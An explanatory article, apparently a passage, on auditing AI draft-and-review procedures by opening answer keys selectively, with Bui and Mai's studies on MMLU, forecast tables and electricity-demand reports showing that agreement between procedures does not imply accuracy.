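Only items 2 and 3 can separate the reviewers' scores, and before the team opens any keys, either reviewer could be ahead by two. If the key to item 2 is B, Reviewer 1 leads by one. Reviewer 2 could still tie the score with item 3 but not take the lead, so the team can choose Reviewer 1 after opening one of the four keys. If the key to item 2 is D, both reviewers are wrong on that item, and the team has to open the key to item 3 as well.

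The stopping rule generalises this reasoning. For a proposed choice and each rival, the team calculates

rival's largest possible lead = its lead on opened items + unopened items where the two answers differ.

The audit can stop once it finds a procedure that no rival could beat by more than h right answers, where h is the number the team is willing to give up. With h = 7, a procedure doesn't qualify if even one rival could still lead it by 8. Choosing a qualifying procedure gives up at most h right answers whatever the unopened keys contain, because each rival's largest possible lead is calculated as if all those keys favoured the rival. This guarantee applies only to the batch under audit and doesn't replace a significance test for future items.

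If the reviews also cost money, the order in which the team buys reviews and keys affects the total cost. Suppose a review costs one unit, a key costs four, and the reviewer agrees with the draft three times out of four. If the team buys the review first, it needs the key only after a disagreement, so settling one item costs an average of 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2 units. Buying the key first always costs four units.

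Bui and Mai tested the audit on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each of four models wrote drafts, and the other three reviewed them. For each writer, the audit covered 700 questions and allowed a shortfall of seven answers. Opening keys in random order took 599 on average. Randomly opening only the keys to questions on which the procedures gave different answers took 250. Bui and Mai's method, which favours keys likely to narrow the rivals' leads, took 223. Most of the saving comes from skipping questions on which every procedure gives the same answer, which any team can do without special software.

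On 1,000 new questions, procedures chosen using the audit averaged 79.69% accuracy, compared with 76.75% for those chosen by solo score. The 2.94-point gain has a confidence interval of 1.51 to 4.37. For GPT-5.4-mini's drafts, the audit favored release without review, which was 4.8 points more accurate than using the reviewer with the best solo score. A team should therefore always include the unreviewed draft among its options.

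The gain came from judging final answers, not from the order in which the audit opened keys, since the choices made after opening all 700 keys averaged 79.98%. That average rose to 80.30% when the options also included answers the reviewers gave without seeing the draft, so answers produced without any review were again hard to beat. Bui and Mai's questions came from a set on which models often disagree, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary work.

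Their second study found no gain from review. They generated 896 small tables of actual and forecast values and asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to pick the correct value of a statistic, such as the average size of the forecast error, from four options. The same model then reviewed its answers under three different instructions. In one table the average error was 4. The draft gave 5, and the three reviews gave 4, 5 and 1.

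On 512 new tables, the reviewer chosen by the audit and the one chosen by solo score were both 32.81% accurate, with a confidence interval for the difference of about −4.6 to +4.5 points. The drafts were right on 154 tables, and the three reviewers' final answers were right on 168, 168 and 175. No selection method could have gained much, because the reviewers were one weak model with different prompts and even the best was right on only about a third of the tables.

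### Agreement is not accuracy

Bui and Mai's third study used 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore, each giving the average size of the forecast error over 56 half-hour periods. For each one, a model had chosen a calculation, run it in a notebook and quoted a figure. The team could publish either the quoted figure or the notebook's latest result.

The model's figure and the notebook's figure differed in only five of the 48 reports. In one, the model quoted 35.77 megawatts and the notebook produced −99.36, which is impossible for an average of absolute errors. The correct value from the source data was 40.34, so both figures were wrong. Both were also wrong in the other four, so the two procedures tied across all 48 reports, because their figures matched in the remaining 43.

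Bui and Mai then recalculated the remaining 43 reports, where the figures agreed. Of these, 8 were right and 35 were wrong, so each procedure was right on only 8 of 48. The five checks had correctly settled which procedure to prefer, but they did not show that neither was fit to publish.

A team that checks only disagreements to save money should therefore add a random sample of agreements. In this case, checking even three would probably have revealed an error, because the chance that all three were right was less than 1 in 200.
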